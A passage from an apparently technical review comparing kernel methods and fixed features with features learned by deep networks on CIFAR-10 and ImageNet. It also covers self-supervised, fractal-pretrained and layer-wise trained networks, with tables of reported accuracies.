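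$$k_{\mathrm{NTK}}(x,x')=\mathbb E_{\theta}\left[\frac{\partial f(\theta,x)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial f(\theta,x')}{\partial\theta}\right],$$

averaged over the random starting weights.

A network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons shows why:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\rho(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each weight affects the output with a strength of about $1/\sqrt N$, so gradient descent also moves it by about $1/\sqrt N$. This changes the output by about $1/N$ per neuron, or about 1 across all $N$ neurons. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01. The network can fit the labels while every neuron responds to images almost exactly as before training. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden representation does not change.

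*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) makes the same point about infinitely wide Bayesian networks, whose kernel depends only on settings chosen before training. But width alone does not prevent a network from learning features, because the argument also depends on the factor $1/\sqrt N$ and the size of the training steps. The networks in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) used a different scaling of weights and learning rates, and they kept the same advantage over kernels on artificial tasks as their width increased.

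### Networks and their own kernels on CIFAR-10

A network and its tangent kernel have the same architecture, but only the network can change its features, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of what feature learning adds. Arora and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or normalisation layers. In the table, "pooling" means averaging each channel over the whole image before the classifier.

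| Layers | Network, no pooling (%) | Kernel, no pooling (%) | Network, pooling (%) | Kernel, pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

With three layers, the kernels outperform the networks, although one of those networks did not fit its training images. Deeper networks outperform their kernels, which gain little or nothing from extra layers. This agrees with the finding that wavelets do about as well as learned weights in the first two layers of a network.

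The gap can also be measured in training images. The 11-layer kernel with pooling had an error of 48.1% with 2,000 training images and 22.6% with 50,000. If the error kept falling at this rate, the kernel would match the network's 17.1% with about 160,000 images, roughly three times as many as the network used. This rough extrapolation from two points suggests that on CIFAR-10 fixed features need only a few times more data than learned ones to reach the same error.

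Other groups then raised kernel accuracy considerably, partly by adjusting the kernels to the images. In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) cut 2,048 patches at random from the training images, whitened them, and used them as a layer in front of a random-feature kernel. Shankar and colleagues whitened whole images. Neither step uses labels. The table separates these steps from augmentation with mirrored copies.

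| Kernel | Fitted to unlabelled images | Mirrored copies | Kernel accuracy (%) | Same network, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no | no | 80.8 | – |
| Li and colleagues | no | yes | 82.2 | – |
| Li and colleagues | patches | no | 87.3 | – |
| Li and colleagues | patches | yes | 88.9 | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, 5 layers | no | no | 77.7 | 87.8 |
| Shankar and colleagues, 5 layers | whitening | no | 85.8 | 89.8 |
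| Shankar and colleagues, 10 layers | whitening | no | 87.5 | 91.2 |
| Shankar and colleagues, 10 layers, Gaussian | whitening | yes | 89.8 | 93.4 |

Patches add about 6.6 points to the kernel of Li and colleagues, and mirrored copies add about 1.5. Whitening adds 8.1 points to the five-layer kernel but only 2.0 to the matching network, which narrows the gap between them from 10.1 to 4.0 points. Much of the apparent disadvantage of a fixed kernel therefore comes from ignoring the statistics of the images, which a trained network can learn by itself.

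Even the results in the rows without mirrored copies benefit from a kind of augmentation. Li and colleagues prove that pooling over the whole image has the same effect on a kernel as training on every shifted copy of every image, if pixels shifted off one side re-enter on the other. They obtained 80.8% by pooling over smaller shifts. Without pooling, their best random-feature kernel reached 66.8%.

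The highest scores are also slightly inflated. Li and colleagues tried many settings and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. Shankar and colleagues gained about half a point from two extra techniques, one of which they tuned on the test set. Their most accurate kernel also replaces the ReLU formula with a Gaussian one, so it does not exactly match the corresponding network.

Li and colleagues also found that, without patches, the tangent kernel reached 81.4% and the random-feature kernel 82.2%. So in the infinitely wide limit, training every layer brought no advantage over training only the last one. The tangent kernel therefore does not capture whatever real networks gain from training their early layers.

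The networks' remaining lead over kernels does not clearly grow with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, the best kernel of Shankar and colleagues reached 68.2% accuracy with mirrored copies of the images. The network reached 71.4% without normalisation layers, a lead about as large as on CIFAR-10, and 74.7% with them.

Networks can also make much more use of augmentation. The 10-layer network's accuracy rose to 96.0% with random crops and partly masked images. A kernel method has to treat each altered copy as another training image, so 100 copies per image would make the matrix $K$ 10,000 times larger.

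### Patches from unlabelled images on ImageNet

Exact convolutional kernels also require too much computation to use on ImageNet. Shankar and colleagues needed about 1,000 GPU hours for their largest matrices on CIFAR-10. The computation grows with the square of both the number of images and the number of pixels per image. ImageNet has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and, at 224×224, 49 times as many pixels per image, so it would require about 1.6 million times as much computation.

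The patch representation of Thiry and colleagues avoids the problem because its feature vector $\Phi(x)$ is short enough to compute explicitly. A linear classifier on $\Phi(x)$ is a kernel method with $k(x,x')=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$, and gradient descent can fit it without computing the matrix $K$.

In this shallow setting, learning the patches from labels adds almost nothing. When Thiry and colleagues trained 2,048 patches together with the classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy differed by only 0.1 points from that with randomly chosen patches. Taking the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The patches for a single layer need to be typical pieces of photographs, but their source hardly matters.

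On ImageNet, the best version of the patch-based method with a linear classifier reached 36.0% top-1 accuracy, which closes about a fifth of the gap between scattering (27.0%) and ResNet-18 (69.8%). On CIFAR-10, the method reached 82.5% with the same number of patches, which closes more than half of the gap between scattering and ResNet-20.

The reduced image size probably explains only part of the remaining gap. Thiry and colleagues cite losses of 5 to 10 points for standard networks on 64×64 images, but even a 10-point gain at full size would close less than half of the gap between patches and ResNet-18. Fisher vectors, a mostly unsupervised representation, did better than patches, reaching 54.3%. Thiry and colleagues leave them out of their comparison, though they describe their method as better than all earlier ones without representation learning.

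### A target that depends on a few inputs

On artificial problems, the difference between fixed and learned features can be far larger than on CIFAR-10, and one case has a short proof. Suppose each example has $d$ inputs, each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner does not know which $k$ inputs matter, so there are $M=\binom dk$ possible sets.

Any two of these products are uncorrelated, so as functions they are perpendicular to each other. After $n$ examples, a kernel method can only output a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $k(\cdot,x_1),\dots,k(\cdot,x_n)$. These functions are the same whichever product generated the labels. They span a space of at most $n$ dimensions, which cannot contain more than $n$ of the $M$ perpendicular directions. Averaged over the possible targets, the prediction therefore captures at most a fraction $n/M$ of the target's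 variance:

$$\text{average squared error}\ \ge\ 1-\frac nM.$$

No choice of kernel can avoid this bound, because the proof uses only the fact that the kernel does not depend on the labels.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, tested the recursive feature machine, a kernel method that adapts to the labels, on this problem with 50 inputs. It learned the task in all three cases below, and its learned features picked out the inputs that mattered.

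| Inputs in the product | Possible targets | Training examples | Most variance a fixed kernel can explain, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 | 41% |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 | 26% |
| 4 | 230,300 | 50,000 | 22% |

A program that tried all 230,300 products of four inputs would need about 25 examples to find the right one, because a wrong product matches each label only half the time. The fixed kernel needs many more examples because it has to estimate a separate weight for every product that might matter.

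*Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) gives similar results for *multi-index models*, which are smooth functions that depend on a few unknown directions in the input. For a general smooth function, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables divided by the smoothness of the function. If the function is a multi-index model and the method also learns a linear map onto the relevant directions, the number of those directions replaces the number of input variables in the exponent, and the dependence on the number of input variables is polynomial.

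Göring and colleagues observed the difference when the target was a degree-five polynomial in three hidden directions, with 20 inputs. Beyond roughly 1,000 examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than its tangent kernel's. The same happened with a *staircase* function, a sum of products such as $z_7+z_2z_7+z_0z_2z_7$, in which successive terms add new inputs. A network can find $z_7$ from the single-input term and then needs only one more input to build the next product, whereas a fixed kernel cannot build on $z_7$ in this way.

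### Targets built from parts

The parts of an object can take many forms, so they are not simply a few inputs or directions. Cagnetta and colleagues proposed the *random hierarchy model* as an artificial data set with this property. In this model, each class can appear as any of $m$ equivalent groups of features, each of those features as any of $m$ groups of smaller features, and so on down to the inputs. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) lists the work of Cagnetta and colleagues among theoretical models of the structure of images and text.

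With groups of two, four levels and $m=4$, an example has 16 inputs. Generating it takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices among four options, so each class has 4¹⁵, or about a billion, possible examples. But 160 rules describe the whole data set if there are 10 classes and 10 features at each level.

Two examples of the same class may have no input in common, so a similarity computed directly from the inputs gives little information about the class. A network could learn which pairs of inputs are equivalent and replace each pair with one feature, halving the length of the example. The next layer could repeat the step. The count of rules shows that such a short solution exists, but not how many examples gradient descent needs to find it. However, Tomasini and Wyart's experiments on a related model show that deep networks do learn the hierarchy.

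Huang and colleagues consider invariance and composition as explanations for the success of deep networks, and conclude that invariance alone seems insufficient. This is consistent with scattering's results on ImageNet, where most of the gap to learned networks remained despite built-in invariance to small shifts and deformations.

### Recursive feature machines

A *recursive feature machine* gives a kernel method one learned component, a matrix $W$ that transforms the inputs before the kernel compares them:

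$$k_W(x,x')=k(Wx,Wx').$$

It starts with $W$ equal to the identity and fits an ordinary kernel predictor $\hat f$. It then replaces $W$ by a power of the average gradient outer product, the matrix that Beaglehole and colleagues relate to the weights of trained networks:

$$W\leftarrow\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\hat f(x_i)\,\nabla\hat f(x_i)^T\Big)^{s/2}.$$

The exponent $s$ is a setting. The method fits a new predictor with the new $W$, and repeats both steps a few times.

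Suppose there are two inputs, and the label depends only on the first. An imperfect first fit might have the gradients (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) at two training points. The average outer product is then diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, and with $s=1$, $W$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.5. Points that differ by 1 in the first input are now 2 apart, and points that differ by 1 in the second are 0.5 apart. The next fit will therefore depend less on the irrelevant input, and the gradients of that fit will shrink the input further.

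Learning $W$ helps much less on ordinary data than on products of a few inputs. Across 120 tabular datasets, Boix-Adsera and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 85.1% with a learned $W$ and 83.7% for the same kernel without one. Pasternak found that these machines fall behind neural networks on arithmetic problems when some labels are wrong or some kinds of example are rare, and that transforming the training labels removes some or all of this deficit.

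It was also unclear why the gradient formula should describe trained networks at all. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive an exact alternative. If training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to a layer's weights $W$ is zero. Multiplying this condition by $W^T$ gives

$$W^TW=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,h_i^T,$$

where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. They also construct cases in which the earlier formula fails and this one holds. But a recursive feature machine based on the new formula got 85.2% on the tabular data, so the choice between them made no practical difference there.

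For photographs, $W$ is limited mainly because it is a single linear map of the pixels. It can emphasise some patterns over others, but it cannot build features out of other features. The rainbow model is closer to a deep network because its kernel depends on the data through a learned covariance at every layer.

### The feature learning gap

Göring and colleagues define the *feature learning gap* for $m$ training examples as

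$$\Delta(m)=\mathcal E_{\text{kernel}}(m)-\mathcal E_{\text{network}}(m),$$

where each $\mathcal E$ is the error on new examples and the kernel is the network's own tangent kernel. On the polynomial and staircase targets, the gap opened at about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its kernel had comparable errors up to about 10,000 images.

This threshold probably depends on how well the network trains. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, Shankar and colleagues found that a plain network did worse than kernels, but the same network with normalisation layers did better. A positive gap also does not rule out fixed features in general, because it is measured only against the network's tangent kernel, and other fixed kernels can be more accurate. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' best tangent kernel reached 88.4% with patches and mirrored copies, while Shankar and colleagues' best kernel,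 which is not a tangent kernel, reached 89.8%.

Göring and colleagues used the gap to measure the *quality* of learned features. They distinguished this from the *strength* of feature learning, or how much the representation changes, which they measured by how much training changed the tangent kernel. To test whether strength indicates quality, they trained networks on true labels and on shuffled labels, which offer nothing useful to learn.

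On CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel changed by similar amounts with true and shuffled labels. On staircase functions, it changed more with true labels once there were enough examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but hardly changed the network's error on new examples. A measure based on the last layer's representation, related to neural collapse, also did not distinguish true from shuffled labels.

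These results show that a large change in the representation does not guarantee better predictions, but they do not show that networks could do without the change. A network also has to alter its features to memorise random labels, so it is unsurprising that the amount of change looks similar. Evidence that a network's features changed during training is therefore not enough to explain its accuracy on ImageNet. There must also be evidence that the new features help on images outside the training set.

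### Do natural images resemble the theoretical targets?

In the artificial problems, all inputs vary equally and the kernel has no reason to favour the relevant ones. Photographs are different, because most of their variation lies in a few coarse patterns of brightness and colour. Karkada and colleagues worked out what this means for kernels that treat all directions in pixel space alike, such as the Gaussian kernel. They approximate the features of such a kernel by polynomials in the principal directions of the images. The weight that the kernel gives to a polynomial is

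$$\lambda=c_p\,\gamma_1^{p_1}\gamma_2^{p_2}\cdots,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the images along direction $i$, $p_i$ is the power of that direction in the polynomial, $p$ is the sum of the powers, and $c_p$ depends on the kernel. Features with large weights take fewer examples to learn.

If a coarse pattern has variance 1 and a fine one has variance 0.01, the product of two coarse patterns has weight $c_2$ and the product of two fine ones has weight $0.0001\,c_2$. The kernel learns the first product long before the second, although both are equally simple to write down. So a fixed kernel may need few examples for a task that depends on coarse patterns but many for one that depends on fine detail.

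Karkada and colleagues used this formula to predict how fast kernels learn on real photographs, using only the covariance of the images and a polynomial description of the target. On ImageNet images, they accurately predicted how many examples a kernel needs to learn specific polynomials of the pixels. This supports their account of how kernels treat photographs, but the targets in this test were polynomials rather than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the kernels had no convolutional structure.

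The formula suggests why kernels do fairly well on CIFAR-10. Göring and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 target lies largely in the features that the tangent kernel weights heavily, which is not true of staircase functions. They add that the kernels of convolutional networks favour local patterns, which suits photographs. Fixed kernels might suit ImageNet less well because telling apart 120 breeds of dog requires fine detail, but none of these studies measured this.

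There is some evidence that ImageNet resembles the theoretical targets in another way. Guth and colleagues found that each layer of a trained network reduces its input to about 10 to 60 important directions. But after the first layer, these are directions in a learned representation, not in the pixels, so the theorems about a few linear directions do not directly apply.

The direct comparisons between a network and its kernel go no further than CIFAR-100. Of these kernel methods, only the patch representation was trained on ImageNet's labels, and it used reduced images. A stronger test would train a network and a kernel of the same architecture on ImageNet subsets of increasing size. At 32×32 pixels, the kernel matrix for the full training set would take about 650 times as much computation as for CIFAR-10, but subsets would take much less. If the statistical explanation is right, the network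 should need far fewer images per class than the kernel to reach a given accuracy, and the difference should be larger than on CIFAR-10.

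## Whether the gain needs labels, natural images or end-to-end training

A network trained on ImageNet learns from class labels and from more than a million varied photographs. Its training is also *end-to-end*, meaning that all layers are adjusted together to reduce the final classifier's error. Any of these three factors could explain the network's lead over fixed features. Researchers have removed each in turn and measured how much accuracy the network loses.

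### Features learned without labels

*Self-supervised learning* trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. A common version makes two *views* of each image by cropping it at random and changing its colours, then trains the network to match views of the same image. Let $x_i$ and $x_i'$ be the two views of image $i$, and let $s$ measure how similar their representations are. Training raises the value of

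$$p_i=\frac{e^{s(x_i,x_i')}}{e^{s(x_i,x_i')}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{s(x_i,x_j')}},$$

where $j$ runs over other images. If the similarity is 3 for the matching pair and 0 for each of ten other images, $p_i$ is 0.67. If the matching similarity rises to 5, $p_i$ rises to 0.94. The network does well only if its representation ignores the crop and the colours but still tells images apart.

Researchers usually test the features by linear probing, so the labels determine the weights of the linear classifier but not the features.

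*Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022) compared training with and without labels on the same network, ResNet-50, and the same ImageNet photographs. Its self-supervised method, ReLICv2, reached 77.1% top-1 accuracy, compared with 76.5% for ordinary training with labels and 69.3% for an earlier self-supervised method, SimCLR.

With the same type of classifier, Fisher vectors get 54.3% and scattering gets 26–27%. Most of the gap between fixed and learned features therefore remains when the features are learned from unlabelled photographs.

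The comparison somewhat favours ReLICv2. Codesota lists ResNet-50 at 80.4% with a newer supervised recipe, which would put supervised training about 3 points ahead of ReLICv2. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) reports that features from improved supervised training rival or beat self-supervised ones on other tasks. ReLICv2 also had extra help from training on some images with the background removed.

Zarka and colleagues argued that a representation has to learn from labels to remove clutter without also removing the differences between classes. ReLICv2 is evidence against this. Its background removal starts from hand-designed rules for finding the main object, which a separate network refines without labels. People still supply knowledge about what to ignore by choosing the views, but they only have to produce examples of a variation, while the designer of a fixed representation needs a formula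 that removes it.

### How much the training task matters

*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) compared several self-supervised tasks on *vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all the patches in every layer. The table gives top-1 accuracy with a linear classifier after training on ImageNet alone. The supervised figures come from *ViTAMINS* (2026).

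| Training task | Small network (%) | Base network (%) | Large network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the pixels of hidden patches (MAE) | 49.8 | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| Predict the features of hidden patches (Bootleg) | 70.4 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| Match several views (best method listed) | 77.0 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| Predict the labels | 79.8 | 81.8 | – |

In the small network, accuracy with the same photographs and no labels ranges from 49.8% to 77.0%, depending on the training task. Natural images alone are therefore not enough to produce good features, and the task has to favour information that separates objects. Predicting pixels also rewards the network for recording details unrelated to the class.

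Lowe and colleagues' method, Bootleg, hides large blocks of each image and predicts what a slowly updated copy of the network computes for them at several depths. It uses a single view of each image and no alterations designed specifically for photographs, yet comes within 3 points of the best view-matching method with the two larger networks.

The best self-supervised networks score 2.8 and 2.5 points lower than supervised ones of the same size. *Unsupervised Training of Vision Transformers with Synthetic Negatives* (2025) calls the gap considerable, but its self-supervised result is only about 73% after 300 passes through ImageNet. The self-supervised network with 77.0% in the table was trained for 800 passes, compared with 300 for the supervised network, so removing labels lengthened training as well as lowering accuracy.

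Training without labels may reduce accuracy more for modern convolutional networks. *LeJEPA* (2025) reports 78.5% for a self-supervised ConvNeXt V2 Huge, while the much smaller ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reaches about 83% with labels. The two also differ in training method and schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

### Billions of unlabelled images

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 88.4% on ImageNet with a linear classifier on frozen features. The network learned by matching its output for one view of an image to the output of a slowly updated copy of itself for another view, and by predicting the copy's features for hidden patches.

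The best caption-trained network in the same comparison got 89.3%. A network trained on billions of labelled images got 89.5%, under a slightly different test procedure. So at this scale, training without labels or captions lowers accuracy by about 1 point.

This does not show what labels contribute when ImageNet is the only source of images. DINOv3 trained on 1.69 billion images, about 1,300 times as many as ImageNet has, and it has 6.7 billion weights, over 570 times as many as ResNet-18. The test also used 512×512 images. In Lowe and colleagues' table, the best large transformer trained only on ImageNet gets 81.9%. A large transformer from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, gets 85.4%, but it learned from a bigger network as well as from more images.

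Labels could still have influenced the features indirectly, because people chose the images. ImageNet's builders confirmed that each picture shows a named object, and unlabelled ImageNet pictures made up 10% of DINOv3's training batches. Siméoni and colleagues also selected web images that resembled those in existing research datasets. With shorter training, their selected mixture gave 87.2% accuracy and unselected images from the same pool of Instagram posts gave 84.8%, so selection helped, but most of the accuracy did not depend on it.

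*Scaling Language Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained another self-supervised network on web images that others had collected for training with captions. Siméoni and colleagues measured its ImageNet accuracy at 85.9%.

Features learned without labels can support fine distinctions, such as those between species. On iNaturalist 2021, a set of photographs of plant and animal species, DINOv3 got 89.8% with a linear classifier, compared with 87.0% for the best caption-trained network. Adjusting all the weights with labels afterwards seems to add little, as *DINOv2* (2023) reports only modest improvements on ImageNet from doing so with its own network.

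### A single image instead of a million

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, tested how many different photographs a self-supervised network needs. They kept the architecture (AlexNet), training method and number of training pictures the same, but cut all 1.28 million pictures from one 2,560×1,920-pixel photograph. The crops could be as small as a thousandth of the photograph, and the researchers also randomly rotated, mirrored and recoloured them.

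The table shows the ImageNet top-1 accuracy of a linear classifier applied to the output of each convolutional layer. DeepCluster, one of the three methods tested, repeatedly groups images by their current features and trains the network to predict the groups.

| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
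| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| DeepCluster, 1,000 photographs | 19.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| DeepCluster, all of ImageNet | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| Labels, all of ImageNet | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

When DeepCluster is trained on one photograph instead of all of ImageNet, it loses nothing in the first layer, 1 point in the second and 9.6 points in the fifth. Variety in the training images therefore matters mainly in the later layers, where a network could learn what different examples of an object have in common. A single photograph contains many edges and textures but few examples of any object.

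In Asano and colleagues' table, training on one image is as good as training on millions of labelled ones for the first layer only. Training with labels is 4.8 points ahead in the second layer and 11.7 points ahead in the third, so the table doesn't support their claim that this holds for the "first few layers".

They also froze the first two layers and retrained the rest of AlexNet with labels. Accuracy was 52.5% with layers learned from one photograph, compared with 59.4% for full training and 42.6% with random layers. Scattering in place of the first two layers gave 49.2%.

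This 10-point loss for scattering seems to conflict with the results of Oyallon and colleagues, whose hybrid networks matched AlexNet and scored only 0.2 points below ResNet-18. The results probably differ because they designed their learned layers to take scattering's many channels as input, whereas AlexNet's later layers were designed to follow its own early ones. The result for one photograph may therefore also understate how good the early layers learned from it are.

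The random alterations are essential. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a different method and a single drawing, training on exact copies of the drawing produced features hardly better than random ones. Cropping at different scales alone added 10 to 14 points in every layer. As with ReLICv2, much of the information comes from the alterations people chose.

Asano and colleagues concluded that self-supervision could not match training with labels in the deeper layers, even with millions of images. ReLICv2 has since overturned this for ResNet-50. DeepCluster is also much weaker than current methods, so a newer method might learn more from one photograph than the table shows.

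### Fractals instead of photographs

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, replaced photographs with computer-generated fractals. To draw a fractal, a program starts from a point, then repeatedly picks a rule at random from a small set, applies it to the current point and plots the result. For example, in one dimension, the rules $x\mapsto x/3$ and $x\mapsto x/3+2/3$, starting from 0, produce points that never fall in the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, in the middle third of either remaining piece, and so on. The fractals in the experiment are two-dimensional and use two to eight rules.

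Each set of rules defines a class, and small changes to its coefficients produce different images of that class. The network learns to recognise which rules generated an image. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) calls this *formula-driven supervised learning*. The method needs labels, but a program supplies them.

Kataoka and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on fractals and then *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they continued training all its layers on labelled photographs.

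| First training stage | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 62.7 | 76.1 |
| Fractals, 1,000 classes | 93.4 | 75.7 | 70.3 |
| Fractals, 10,000 classes | 94.1 | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| Places (labelled photographs of scenes) | 94.2 | 76.9 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet | 96.8 | 84.6 | – |

On the two CIFAR datasets, pre-training on fractal images is about as useful as pre-training on Places. On ImageNet, pre-training on fractals gives accuracy 4.6 points lower than starting from random weights. Pre-training on Places does just as badly, so the fine-tuning settings may be the cause rather than the fractals. When Kataoka and colleagues fine-tuned on Places instead, pre-training on 10,000 classes of fractals raised accuracy slightly, from 49.9% with random weights to 50.8%.

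Fine-tuning can change all of the fractal features, so these accuracies do not show how good those features are. For a better test, Kataoka and colleagues froze part of the network, a ResNet-50 with five groups of convolutional layers, before fine-tuning on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Groups frozen after training on fractals | Accuracy on 100 classes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.7 |
| First | 77.9 |
| First two | 77.5 |
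| First three | 71.0 |
| First four | 55.0 |
| All five | 21.2 |

A network trained only on the photographs of these 100 classes got 75.3%. So a ResNet-50 can learn its first two groups of layers, ten layers in total, without photographs and still beat ordinary training on this smaller set. With all five groups frozen, accuracy is far above the 1% of random guessing but too low to be useful. As with training on a single photograph, early layers can learn from almost any rich source of edges and textures, but later ones can't.

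The choice of pattern still matters. On the same 100 classes, fine-tuning all layers gave 79.7% after training on a type of smooth random noise and 73.0% after training on random curves, which was worse than having no first stage. *MoireDB* (2025) describes VisualAtom, a later collection that uses a different formula to produce images with complex outlines, and proposes another based on interference fringes.

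Recent results also suggest that synthetic starting points add little when many photographs are available. *Procedural Core* (2026) tests a procedural method for setting a small vision transformer's starting weights before self-supervised training on ImageNet. Compared with a random start, it improved accuracy by 0.6 points after 100 passes and 0.3 points after 300, when it reached 72.3%. (The classifier in this test assigns each image the class of its nearest neighbours.)

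### Training one layer at a time

In end-to-end training, an early layer can learn features that are useful only because of what later layers do with them. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, tested whether this coordination is necessary. They trained the first layer together with a temporary classifier, froze the layer, and discarded the classifier. They then trained a second layer on top of the first in the same way, and so on. Layer $j$ computes

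$$x_{j+1}=\rho(W_jx_j),\qquad z_{j+1}=C_jx_{j+1},$$

where $x_j$ is the output of the frozen layers below, $W_j$ is the new convolution, $C_j$ is the temporary classifier and $z_{j+1}$ contains the class scores. Only $W_j$ and $C_j$ change at this stage.

If the resolution stays the same, adding the best new layer can't raise the network's training error, though it may not lower it. After a ReLU, all the values in $x_j$ are nonnegative, so the new layer could copy them and the previous classifier would work as before.

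In the simplest version, the temporary classifier is linear. In other versions it has one or two hidden layers of its own, so each stage trains two or three hidden layers together.

| Network | Hidden layers trained together | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight stages | 1 | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| Eight stages | 2 | 65.7 | 86.3 |
| Eight stages | 3 | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| VGG-11 | 3 | 67.6 | 88.0 |
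| VGG-11 | all | 67.9 | 88.0 |
| AlexNet | all | 56.5 | 79.1 |
| VGG-13 | all | 69.9 | 89.3 |

VGG-11 provides the best comparison because both rows have the same final architecture and the same number of passes through ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy is only 0.3 points lower without end-to-end training. The comparisons with AlexNet and VGG-13 are less exact because the architectures differ.

In the simplest version, top-5 accuracy rose from about 23% after the first layer to about 80% after the eighth. A deep network can therefore become accurate on ImageNet by improving linear classification one layer at a time, without feedback from later layers.

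But always choosing the layer that helps a linear classifier most is not the best strategy. In tests on CIFAR-10, layers trained this way separated the classes faster at first, but training two or three hidden layers at a time gave better results in the end. Early layers apparently need to produce features that become useful only after further non-linear operations. A little joint training is enough for this, at least in networks like VGG-11. Belilovsky and colleagues did not test the method on residual networks such as ResNet-18.

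### Which layers can do without each ingredient

The table lists the closest comparisons. All accuracies are top-1, and they are not comparable across rows because the tests differ.

| Ingredient removed | Layers affected | With it (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | all of ResNet-50 except the classifier | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| End-to-end training | all of VGG-11, trained up to three layers at a time | 67.9 | 67.6 |
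| Variety of photographs | first two layers of AlexNet | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| Variety of photographs | all five convolutional layers of AlexNet | 30.6 | 21.0 |
| Photographs (100 classes) | first ten layers of ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 77.5 |
| Photographs (100 classes) | all convolutional layers of ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 21.2 |

Neither labels nor end-to-end training is needed at any depth in these networks, though going without them lowers accuracy by up to about 3 points when ReLICv2 is compared with the newer supervised recipe. Photographs are unnecessary only in the early layers, which fixed wavelets can also replace. In the later layers, every substitute for a large and varied set of photographs lost much of the accuracy.

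These losses in accuracy can't simply be added up, because each network may rely on the ingredients it kept. Belilovsky and colleagues used labels at every stage, so each new layer was given direct information about the classes. ReLICv2 used no labels but trained all its layers together. Neither experiment shows how well a network would do on ImageNet if it learned each layer separately and without labels. The wavelet network of Passi and colleagues comes closest to testing this, but only in its first five layers and on a small subset of ImageNet.
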